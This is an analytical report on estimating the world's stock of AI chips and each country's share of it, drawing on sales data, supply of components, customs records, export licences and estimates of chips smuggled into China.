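The first estimate rested on reasonable evidence. Epoch AI estimates that about 1 million Trainium2s were running at the end of 2025 at Amazon's two large sites for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. To get a total from this, it had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2s were at those sites (70% to 85%) and what share of all Trainium2s Anthropic used (60% to 90%). A later version of this calculation gives 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The true figure is barely inside that interval. At two-thirds of an H100 per chip, the January error came to about 740,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published that month, put the world total at more than 15 million H100e, so the wrong guess about Amazon's chips had inflated the total by about 5%.

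Counts of Amazon's other chips are still largely guesswork. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3, which Amazon launched in December 2025. Estimates of how many older chips Amazon deployed in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million, though each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power.

The main reference point for AMD is a statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. AMD usually reports that revenue combined with sales of ordinary server processors. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips made up between 25% and 53% of the combined revenue in 2025, depending on the quarter.

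### What China makes for itself

Huawei doesn't publish its sales of AI chips, so Epoch AI combines estimates from analysts and journalists. Most estimates for 2024 are between 400,000 and 450,000 Ascend 910Bs, Huawei's main AI chip at the time, although the Financial Times reported only 200,000. The estimates for 2025 differ in both the number of chips and the split between the 910B and the newer 910C, which is more than twice as fast. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected mostly 910Cs, while the brokerage Bernstein expected equal numbers of each. The last column below converts their figures to H100e at Epoch AI's rates of about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

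| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | 70,000–150,000 |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei in 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Bernstein's estimate is well outside it, and the Commerce Department's is far below it. Epoch AI reasonably prefers SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed, but the interval is narrower than the range of estimates from Epoch AI's sources. Epoch AI warns in the database notes against taking the Huawei intervals "too literally". For a treaty that China might join, an interval that covers all the serious estimates would be easier to defend.

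Some of this disagreement may come from different definitions of a Chinese chip. Huawei long relied on dies from TSMC and memory from abroad, and Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. If so, two estimators could agree about every chip Huawei sold and still report totals of 200,000 and 800,000. Where the die was made doesn't affect the world total, as long as estimators count each finished chip once.

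Forecasts of Huawei's output depend on its stockpile of foreign parts, which can run out. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US export controls on this memory took effect. Huawei's 910B chip uses four stacks. If a 910C, which joins two 910B dies, uses eight, then Huawei needed about 5.6 million stacks for the 2025 output that Epoch AI estimates. That one month of imports could have supplied the whole year, if they all went to Huawei. An analyst who thinks the stockpile is nearly gone will forecast much lower output for 2026 than one who thinks it is still large.

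The other main source of disagreement about Chinese production is yield, the fraction of dies on a wafer (the silicon disc they are made on) that work. SMIC doesn't publish its yields for Huawei's dies. An analyst who assumes a 40% yield will estimate twice as many chips from the same number of wafers as one who assumes 20%.

Chips from Cambricon, a smaller company based in Beijing, are much easier to count because its annual report states how many units it sold. It sold 117,436 in 2025, from which Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips meant for use outside data centres. The speed of the remaining 110,000 is uncertain. Epoch AI counts each as 0.26 H100e, based on a reported 8-bit speed. A published 16-bit figure would imply about 0.35, if the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits. Cambricon therefore sold roughly 29,000 to 38,000 H100e in 2025, very little compared with Huawei.

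Huawei's own output is small next to Nvidia's. If Nvidia kept selling at its October rate until the end of 2025, it sold about 8.5 million H100e that year, and Huawei made about 6% as much. In 2026 Huawei will probably make under 4% as much as Nvidia. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, or roughly 460,000 H100e. If Nvidia's sales grow 2.5-fold, in line with recent growth in the world's new compute, Huawei's planned output would be about 2% of Nvidia's. Huawei would need to make the equivalent of about 1.1 million 910Cs to reach 4%, which is possible, since Epoch AI believes it made twice as many 910Cs in 2025 as Bloomberg reported.

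### Checking the count against parts

Analysts can test a sales estimate without using prices. Every AI chip uses scarce parts, nearly all of which come from a few suppliers. If the estimated number of chips would have required more parts than the world produced, the estimate is too high.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its AI Chip Components data covers three inputs. The first is advanced wafers, most of which come from TSMC. The second is CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging a processor and its memory on one base, and the third is HBM. Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of chips by what each one needs, then adds an allowance for parts lost to faulty production. For packaging, the formula is

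$$\text{packaging wafers} = \frac{\text{chips}}{\text{packages per wafer} \times \text{packaging yield}}$$

Epoch AI then compares the result with supply in the period when the factories would have used the parts, usually two or three months before the sale. The supply figures are also estimates. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses industry reports that capacity reached 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. For memory, it starts from the manufacturer Micron's statement that the whole market was worth about $35 billion that year.

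Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used an estimated 87% of the packaging supply, 90% of the memory and 10% of the advanced wafers in 2025. Using different assumptions about stocks and manufacturing times, Epoch AI also estimated their shares at above 90% for packaging and about 12% for wafers.

The intervals come from 10,000 simulated runs, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Demand for memory in 2025 exceeded supply in about 5% of the runs, and demand for packaging did so in almost none. The top of the 90% interval for the four companies' share of memory is therefore about 100%. The count passes the test, but narrowly.

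This check is much better at detecting a count that is too high than one that is too low. The four companies already account for 90% of the memory, so the true number of chips can't be more than about 11% above the estimate unless the supply figure is also too low or the chips need less memory than Epoch AI assumes. A smaller undercount could go unnoticed, because companies outside the four might have used the remaining parts. For example, the 460,000 Blackwells missing from the model would have needed roughly $1.3 to $2 billion of memory at $15 per gigabyte, or 4 to 6% of the 2025 supply, so there was enough left over to make them. Wafers are of little use here because most of them go into phones and other products. There would have been enough wafers even if Epoch AI had missed half of all AI chips.

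The results also agree with other analysts' estimates. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For 2025, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of memory at 69%, and the research firm TrendForce puts it at 68%. Epoch AI and JP Morgan differ more on Google's chips in 2025, at 81,000 and 96,000 packaging wafers respectively, although JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom makes for other customers. The agreement is encouraging, but the other analysts don't publish their methods and may be relying on some of the same reports.

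Counting parts can also uncover chips that a sales count misses. About 36% of the memory made in the last quarter of 2024 went somewhere other than the four American companies, falling to 15% a quarter later, which fits the reports of Chinese stockpiling. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which were probably meant for China. They amount to about 700,000 H100e, more than Huawei's estimated output for the whole year, and a sales count leaves them out until they are sold.

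### The world total and how fast it grows

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the six makers it tracks had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, with more than half of that computing power sold in 2025. It believes all other designers' chips together provide less than 10% of the world's AI compute. One of these designers, Meta, has installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras designed much of the rest.

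Most intervals in the database cover one chip model in one quarter, so the interval for the total depends on how the errors combine. The table adds up the estimates for July to September 2025, using Epoch AI's revised figure of 290,000 Trainium2s for Amazon. The low column gives the total if the true figure for every chip model was at the bottom of its 90% interval, and the high column gives the total if every one was at the top.

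| Maker | Central estimate (H100e) | All low | All high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,373,000 | 2,022,000 | 2,791,000 |
| Google | 796,000 | 578,000 | 1,037,000 |
| AMD | 203,000 | 131,000 | 291,000 |
| Amazon | 195,000 | 195,000 | 195,000 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 109,000 | 160,000 |
| Total | 3,700,000 | 3,036,000 | 4,475,000 |

If all the errors went in the same direction, the total could be 18% too high or 21% too low. If they were independent, many would cancel, and the 90% interval would narrow to about 8% below the central figure and 9% above it. The actual uncertainty is probably between these two cases. Errors in the B200 and B300 prices are likely to be correlated, because Epoch AI derives one price from the other, but they are mostly unrelated to errors in Broadcom's margin or Huawei's yields. For the stock of 20 million, that suggests an interval wider than 18–22 million but narrower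 than 16–24 million. Neither range allows for a mistake like the one about Trainium2 in January 2026, when the evidence supported the wrong number.

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the compute sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By October 2026, it put growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months, which is below the earlier interval. If the newer estimate has the same proportional uncertainty as the older one, its interval is about 2.0 to 3.1. Both estimates can be right, because sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and any trend that includes that year is steeper. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

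The growth rate matters because any published total is already out of date. At the end of October 2026, Nvidia's latest results covered sales only up to July. If the stock has grown 2.6-fold a year since the end of 2025, as the world's 8-bit compute did over the past year, it passed 40 million H100e around the end of September 2026. Uncertainty about growth makes this projection less reliable than the count it starts from. If growth is between 2.0-fold and 3.1-fold a year, projecting three months ahead multiplies the total by 1.19 to 1.33, which adds an error of about 6% either way. Projecting six months ahead roughly doubles that error.

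## Assigning chips to countries from customs records and export licences

The world total, estimated from chip designers' sales, was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. To divide that total among countries, an estimator has to find out who bought the chips and where they went. Companies, customs offices and export-control agencies keep records that help, though none keeps them to measure AI compute.

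### Billing addresses

Nvidia's annual report divides revenue by the country where customers are billed. In the financial year to January 2025, the United States accounted for 47% of revenue, Singapore for 18%, Taiwan for 16% and China, including Hong Kong, for 13%.

These figures show where customers were billed. Nvidia says in the same report that many customers centralise their invoicing in Singapore, and that shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue. Dividing Nvidia's chips by billing address would therefore overstate Singapore's share by at least 16 percentage points. Because Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute, this error alone would assign about a tenth of a year's new capacity to the wrong country.

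Taiwan's figure is too high for a similar reason. Server makers there buy the chips, build them into machines and export most of the machines. Both distortions lower the American figure, since much of the hardware billed to Singapore and Taiwan ends up in American data centres.

### Following the buyers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the companies that own them. It covers the largest American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI, and Chinese customers as a group. Epoch AI divides its estimate of total sales of each chip type among these owners, using chip vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It warns that it relies heavily on the research that analysts share publicly, and that its data can't replace the research they sell.

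Some chips are easy to assign. Google keeps most of its TPUs, and Amazon installs its Trainium chips in its own data centres. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia rarely names its many customers and often sells to them through server makers.

The 71% share held by five American companies at the end of 2025 comes from these data, which put Chinese companies at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. xAI had another 3% if it owned about as much as it used. The data don't show the nationality of the owners of the remaining fifth. Some are American, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, and others are foreign governments, telecoms companies and start-ups. The American share of ownership could therefore be anywhere from 74% to about 95%, so these data can't show whether the United States would meet an 80% threshold alone.

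They also don't show where each chip is. Microsoft, Google and Amazon run data centres in dozens of countries, and they count a server that Microsoft owns in Malaysia as American. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that they don't show who uses each chip either.

### Trade codes

Customs offices record goods when they cross a border, so their data are the closest match to the location basis. Each shipment gets a code from the Harmonized System, an international list of goods. Countries share the first six digits and add their own after that. Nobody designed the list with AI in mind, and AI hardware can fall under at least four of its codes.

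| Code | AI hardware it can include | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | AI chips not yet mounted on a board | Processors for phones, cars and PCs |
| 8471.50 | AI servers | Ordinary servers and server processors |
| 8471.80 | AI servers and accelerator cards | Other computer units |
| 8473.30 | Boards carrying AI chips | Other computer parts |

Wove's tariff guide *AMD EPYC Server CPU from China* puts a conventional AMD server processor under 8471.50, the same six-digit code as many AI servers. Longer national codes are more specific, but estimators often can't use them. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), a trade-data report, places graphics processors mainly under the ten-digit American code 8473.30.1180, but uses only the first six digits for its comparisons because not every country reports ten.

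Choosing the wrong customs code can produce absurd estimates of compute share. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 8542.31 as a proxy for AI chips. World imports under that code came to $304 billion in 2023. Hong Kong, a centre for re-exports, ranked first, and the United States took only 4.9%, which would make it a minor holder if import shares were read as compute shares.

American buyers import most of their chips inside other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that about $50 billion of America's net chip imports are hidden in this way. It calculates that American factories and recorded chip imports together account for only half of the chips the country consumes.

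Combining several customs codes instead counts many goods that aren't AI hardware. According to Federal Reserve (2026), the world's AI-related imports were about $24 billion in January 2022 alone, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nvidia's AI chips brought in about $11 billion in the entire following financial year. Part of the gap arises because complete servers cost more than the chips inside them and some goods are counted more than once as they cross several borders, but most of that $24 billion still can't have been AI hardware.

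International trade databases also obscure exports from Taiwan, the most important exporter. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and according to World Trade Atlas, the widely used database BACI includes it in an entry called "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified).

### Using the price to find AI servers

An AI server costs far more than an ordinary one, so the average value per unit can be used to estimate how many imported servers are AI servers. Suppose a country imports 1,000 servers in a month for $60 million. If an ordinary server costs $7,500 and one with eight H100s costs $270,000, then 200 of the machines are AI servers, and they account for $54 million of the total.

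The estimate of what the country spent on AI servers barely depends on which chips they contain, but the estimate of compute depends on them heavily. If each server held eight of Nvidia's newer B200s and cost $400,000, there would be 134 of them, worth $53.5 million. They would hold about 2,700 H100e, compared with 1,600 for the 200 older servers. An estimator therefore needs to know which generation of chips the country was buying, and customs records seldom show it.

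Unit counts can also be misleading, because a trader might declare a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as one unit or as 18 servers. When customs offices publish weights, the price per kilogram can help distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $270,000 it costs around $2,000 per kilogram, while an ordinary server that weighed 25 kilograms and cost $7,500 would come to $300.

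Since January 2026, American customs entries have identified some AI chips directly. The United States charges a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips imported for customers abroad, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The tariff text, reproduced by GOMSA (2026), covers products under subheadings 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 that contain a logic chip meeting set technical parameters. Consilium Law gives the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X as examples. Seven uses are exempt, including use in American data centres, and importers must enter a separate code for each. Customs entries for these chips therefore show the class of hardware and whether it is meant to stay in the country, so there is no need to guess from the price.

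Some trade records name the importer. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, cites press reports that the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. That would buy about 136,000 H100s at $270,000 for eight, or 0.7% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But records this detailed are available for only some countries and periods.

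### Goods that only pass through

A country's imports are not the same as its holdings, because some of the goods leave again. Over any period, the AI compute added in country *i* is

$$N_i = M_i + P_i - X_i$$

where *M* is imports, *P* is domestic production and *X* is exports, including re-exports of goods made elsewhere. All three have to be in H100e.

Subtracting re-exports from imports works well for a country that keeps most of what it imports, but badly for a trading hub. Suppose Hong Kong imports 100,000 H100e and re-exports 90,000, and each figure could be wrong by 5%. The estimate of what stays in Hong Kong is 10,000, but if the two errors are independent, it could be wrong by about 6,700, or 67%. For a country that imports 100,000 and re-exports 2,000, the same 5% errors would make the estimate wrong by only about 5%. Customs data should therefore give a much more precise share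 for the United States than for Singapore, Hong Kong or Malaysia.

Countries also record their trading partners differently. Suppose a factory in Taiwan builds a server and ships it to a distributor in Singapore, which sends it on to a data centre in Malaysia. Malaysia's import statistics will list it under Taiwan if they record the country of origin, and under Singapore if they record the country of shipment. Taiwan's export statistics may list Singapore as the destination, because the exporter may know only the first buyer. Adding up every country's imports would count the server twice, unless the estimator subtracts Singapore's re-exports.

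United Nations guidelines recommend that importers record the country of origin and that exporters record the last destination they know of, so two countries that both follow this advice can publish very different figures for their trade with each other. Some gaps are hard to explain this way, however. For example, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded exporting $0.6 billion to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats this gap as a sign of smuggling.

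The United Nations treats Hong Kong as a separate customs area, so, as AEI points out, a chip that travels from there to the mainland counts as an export, which inflates the world total. The 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong would be missing from mainland import statistics. They could also be missing from Hong Kong's if the traders declared them as goods in transit.

### The AI Chip Imports explorer

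The most direct attempt to estimate national shares is Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced on 27 October 2026. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production and is the source of the 72% share for the United States and the 10% share for China.

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the explorer, says the method makes particular use of the fact that factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. The report wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, but its main figures match Epoch AI's own.

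Almost all finished chips used elsewhere are exported from Taiwan, so the estimates for other countries should add up to Taiwan's total exports. The estimator then has to follow the chips through the places where companies build servers, such as Mexico, to their final destination. The method would become less accurate if chip makers moved packaging to the United States, because a chip packaged and installed in the same country never passes through customs.

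This is already the case for the chips China makes for itself, so the explorer also needs production data. But estimates of Huawei's production differ. If China held 2 million of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, replacing Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output that year with the low end of the US Commerce Department's estimate would cut China's share from 10% to about 8%. An estimator also has to avoid counting an imported die twice, once at customs and again inside a finished Huawei chip.

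China's share depends even more on whether the explorer counts chips or their capacity. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, because it relies on slower chips and faces export controls. These figures imply that the average AI chip in China is about half as fast as the average elsewhere. A treaty that counted chips instead of capacity would nearly double China's measured share.

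Converting dollars to compute at a single world price would cause large errors. If an H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, sells for $12,000, a billion dollars buys about 83,000 of them, or 12,500 H100e. The same money spent on B200s at $37,200 each buys about 68,000 H100e. An estimator who mistook Chinese purchases of H20s for B200s would therefore overstate the compute China bought by a factor of more than five.

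### How the shares are moving

The American share is rising. According to 何, the United States acquired 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% of all compute added since 2022. If the world's stock was growing 2.6-fold a year, about 38% of the stock at the end of June had been added in the previous six months, and the American share at the end of 2025 would have been about 68%.

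An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the United States' share of "frontier" AI capacity at about 75% at the end of 2025, which differs by seven points from Epoch AI's other figure for the same date. The two figures may well measure different things, since a count limited to frontier hardware would leave out many of the slower chips that China uses. But if a treaty didn't define "AI compute", two governments could choose different figures from the same organisation.

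If the United States kept acquiring 78% of new compute at that rate of growth, its share would reach about 74% by the end of 2026 and 77% a year later. A count six months out of date would then be wrong by around two points, even without measurement error. Under these assumptions, the United States alone would get close to 80% but never reach it.

China's share is 10% in the explorer but just over 5% in the AI Chip Owners data. Much of the difference could be smuggled chips, which the ownership data leave out. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e to the ownership data would raise China's share to about 8.5%. Differences in the dates covered, or foreign-owned hardware in China, might account for the rest. The two datasets are not fully independent, because Epoch AI produced both and has to estimate Huawei's output for each.

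### What an export licence records

An application for an American export licence identifies the exporter, the buyer, any intermediaries and the end user. It also gives the type and quantity of goods, their price, their destination and their intended use. One application can therefore show where a chip is going, who will own it and who will use it. Customs records usually show outsiders only where it is going.

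Adding up the quantities approved in export licences will usually overstate how many chips were shipped, because a licence permits a shipment but doesn't prove that it happened. American licences are normally valid for four years, and an exporter may use only part of one. Two server makers competing for the same order might also each obtain a licence for it, although only one will make the sale.

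The H200 sales to China show how large the difference between approved and actual exports can be. The January 2026 rule could have permitted exports of up to a million chips, according to IFP. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's approval. It moved the capacity to its next generation of chips, but its chief executive said later that month that H200 production would restart. Crawford notes that some of the 879,000 chips Washington had approved by the end of May may never have shipped. If each chip counted as one H100e and the world total were 40 million H100e, crediting China with all 879,000 would add about two percentage points to its share.

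American shipping declarations can show how much of a licence an exporter has used, but only for goods that leave from the United States. Many AI servers travel directly from Taiwan or another assembly country to the buyer. They may still need an American licence, because US rules apply to these chips wherever they are, but they don't pass through American customs, so the US government has to ask the exporter for its records.

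Most of the world's AI chips have no export licence file. A company that buys chips for a data centre in Texas is not exporting anything, so licence files omit the 72% of compute in the United States. They also omit the chips that China makes, which were about 3.5% of the world total at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimates. Licence files could therefore cover at most about a quarter of the world's AI compute. They actually cover much less, because exporters generally need no licence to send these chips to close allies such as Japan and Britain, and smugglers ship chips without one.

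### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule fills part of this gap. It requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. For the American-owned buyers it exempts, it requires reports on their chips instead.

The reports matter for a count because American cloud companies are large builders of data centres abroad. Without them, the bureau would have a record of 20,000 chips licensed to a Malaysian company but would miss 20,000 that Microsoft installed in the same country. Together, the licences and reports should give the bureau a nearly complete list of new, legally traded American chips in the five countries. The separate licences for data centres that serve Chinese customers above the rule's compute threshold will add information about who uses the chips.

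The list will still omit every chip that arrived before the rule took effect. These older chips will be a large share of the total at first, but their share will shrink quickly if the stock keeps growing. At 2.6-fold growth a year, they would make up 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two, assuming that the stock in these countries grows at the same rate as the world's and that nobody moves the older chips elsewhere. If the new rule slows exports to the five countries, their share will fall more slowly.

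The US Bureau of Industry and Security shares export licence applications with the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which help review them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps the information confidential unless the government decides that releasing it is in the national interest, though congressional committees can request it. Malaysia, Brazil and China have no right to see the American files on data centres in their own territory.

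Because it holds the licence data, the United States would know more than anyone else about the chips in several countries that might not have joined the treaty. It could lower the members' calculated share by reporting a high figure for those countries, and China would have little reason to trust a total it couldn't check. The treaty could require the United States to give inspectors the licence files, but the companies named in them would object to revealing their prices and customers.

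American export licences don't help to check the American share. A rival government would have to rely mainly on US import statistics and Taiwan's export records. These records come from different governments, which makes collusion harder. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, and Beijing doesn't recognise Taiwan's government, so China might refuse to accept Taiwanese customs data as independent evidence.

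## Estimating chips that were smuggled or diverted

The United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met part of the demand. The world total already includes smuggled chips, because their designers sold them to someone. But customs records may show a chip in Malaysia when it is in Shenzhen, and correcting that error moves compute from one country's total to another's.

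The effect of smuggling on a trigger depends on which country loses the chips. Suppose the United States and China have joined the treaty and Malaysia hasn't. Moving 100,000 chips from Malaysia's total to China's raises the members' combined share, while moving them from the American total leaves it unchanged. The largest known cases involve companies in Southeast Asia. But in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say they believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

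A few diverted chips also go to countries other than China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. Bloomberg reported an earlier case in which nearly 9,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

Smugglers try to keep AI chips out of the statistics by mislabelling shipments, so an analyst who searches export records for AI servers will miss them. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 server units containing AI chips that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a later shipment declared as electric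 components. Other smugglers have labelled their shipments as tea or toys.

Chip companies and governments know less about smuggling than one might expect. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), point out that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so they have little reason to find out where their chips end up. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what the bureau can investigate inside China.

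### Starting from known cases

The most detailed estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and from evidence of sellers offering them in China. The two results should roughly agree, since nearly every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

The diversion estimate starts from 12 cases in indictments and press investigations, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Almost 90% of that compute comes from two cases, one involving Supermicro, an American server maker (141,000 H100e), and the other Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company (111,000 H100e). No court has ruled on either allegation.

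In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China. Fortune (2026) reports that Supermicro's cofounder Yih-Shyan Liaw, whom prosecutors accuse of masterminding the scheme, has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million of servers reached China, all in April and May 2025. They also state that most of the servers the front company ordered went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers did. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI assumes that between zero and 50,000 of the chips reached China.

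Epoch AI then reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated reports, and divides it by the fraction of smuggling it thinks has been detected. It puts this detection rate at 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. A simplified calculation shows how much the result depends on that guess. The midpoints of the ranges for the two big cases are 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. Adding 30,000 for the other ten cases makes 191,000. Multiplying by 80%, Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of reports, leaves 153,000 H100e to divide by the detection rate.

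| Detection rate | Implied total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full model gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone reproduces nearly the whole interval. The top of the interval is about nine times the bottom, and if the errors are independent and multiply together, knowing the detection rate exactly would shrink that ratio to about two. If the detection rate instead ranges from 10% to 60%, as a footnote in the same report states, knowing it exactly would shrink the ratio to about 3.5.

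Epoch AI bases its 25% estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that smuggled chips are easier to detect than most contraband because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible, but the comparison with tax evasion is weak. Tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they miss by auditing people at random, and nobody has checked a random sample of the world's AI chips.

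### Starting from sellers in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so sellers can advertise, which lets reporters find them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One seller told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

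Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It takes both ranges from Grunewald and Fist. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,570 chips per seller, which gives about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and end users arrange the rest privately, so its estimate of the total is about 144,000.

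The range for sales per seller spans a factor of 59, far wider than the range for the number of sellers. This matters less if sellers' volumes vary independently, because big and small sellers partly average out and the total is fairly predictable. But if reporters misjudged the whole market, every seller's figure is wrong in the same direction and the errors don't average out. Epoch AI's model includes some independent variation and some shared error.

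Fewer reports covered the number of sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widens the range to 20 to 200. It also allows for much larger sellers from April to July, when the US had restricted sales of the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in over $1 billion of AI chips in those months, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of them.

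### Combining the two estimates

The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025 and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines it with the diversion estimate by repeatedly drawing a random value from each and taking a weighted average. The diversion estimate gets more weight because indictments give specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e, or about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

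Averaging the diversion and resale estimates makes the result look more precise than it is. Averaging reduces error if the errors are independent, but these estimates share some evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the evidence on resale, and Epoch AI says it can't tell how many of the chips in the *Financial Times* report came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The combined median is closer to the resale estimate, even though the diversion estimate has more weight, because both distributions have long upper tails, which raise the averages.

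An analyst could instead assume that one of the two estimates is right, without knowing which, and draw each value from one or the other. The 90% interval would then run from roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million H100e. A treaty body should probably use something like this wider interval, since it would have to defend its figure to governments that want a higher or a lower one.

### Other estimates from the same evidence

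Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They built their model from reports by six news outlets and checked it against 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. Listings that mentioned stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data "patchy and likely unreliable". For example, two sellers might have listed the same stock, or a seller might have advertised chips it hoped to obtain.

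They also write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000. In 2023, before most of the press reports, they had estimated a median of 12,500 chips for 2024, assuming a concerted smuggling effort. Their median rose elevenfold in under two years, mainly because reporters investigated the smuggling.

The third estimate is by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. According to Epoch AI, Zakaria projected smuggling in 2025 from the CNAS figure for 2024. The table compares the estimates in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

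| Period | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's total for the two years is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes more of the slower H100s.

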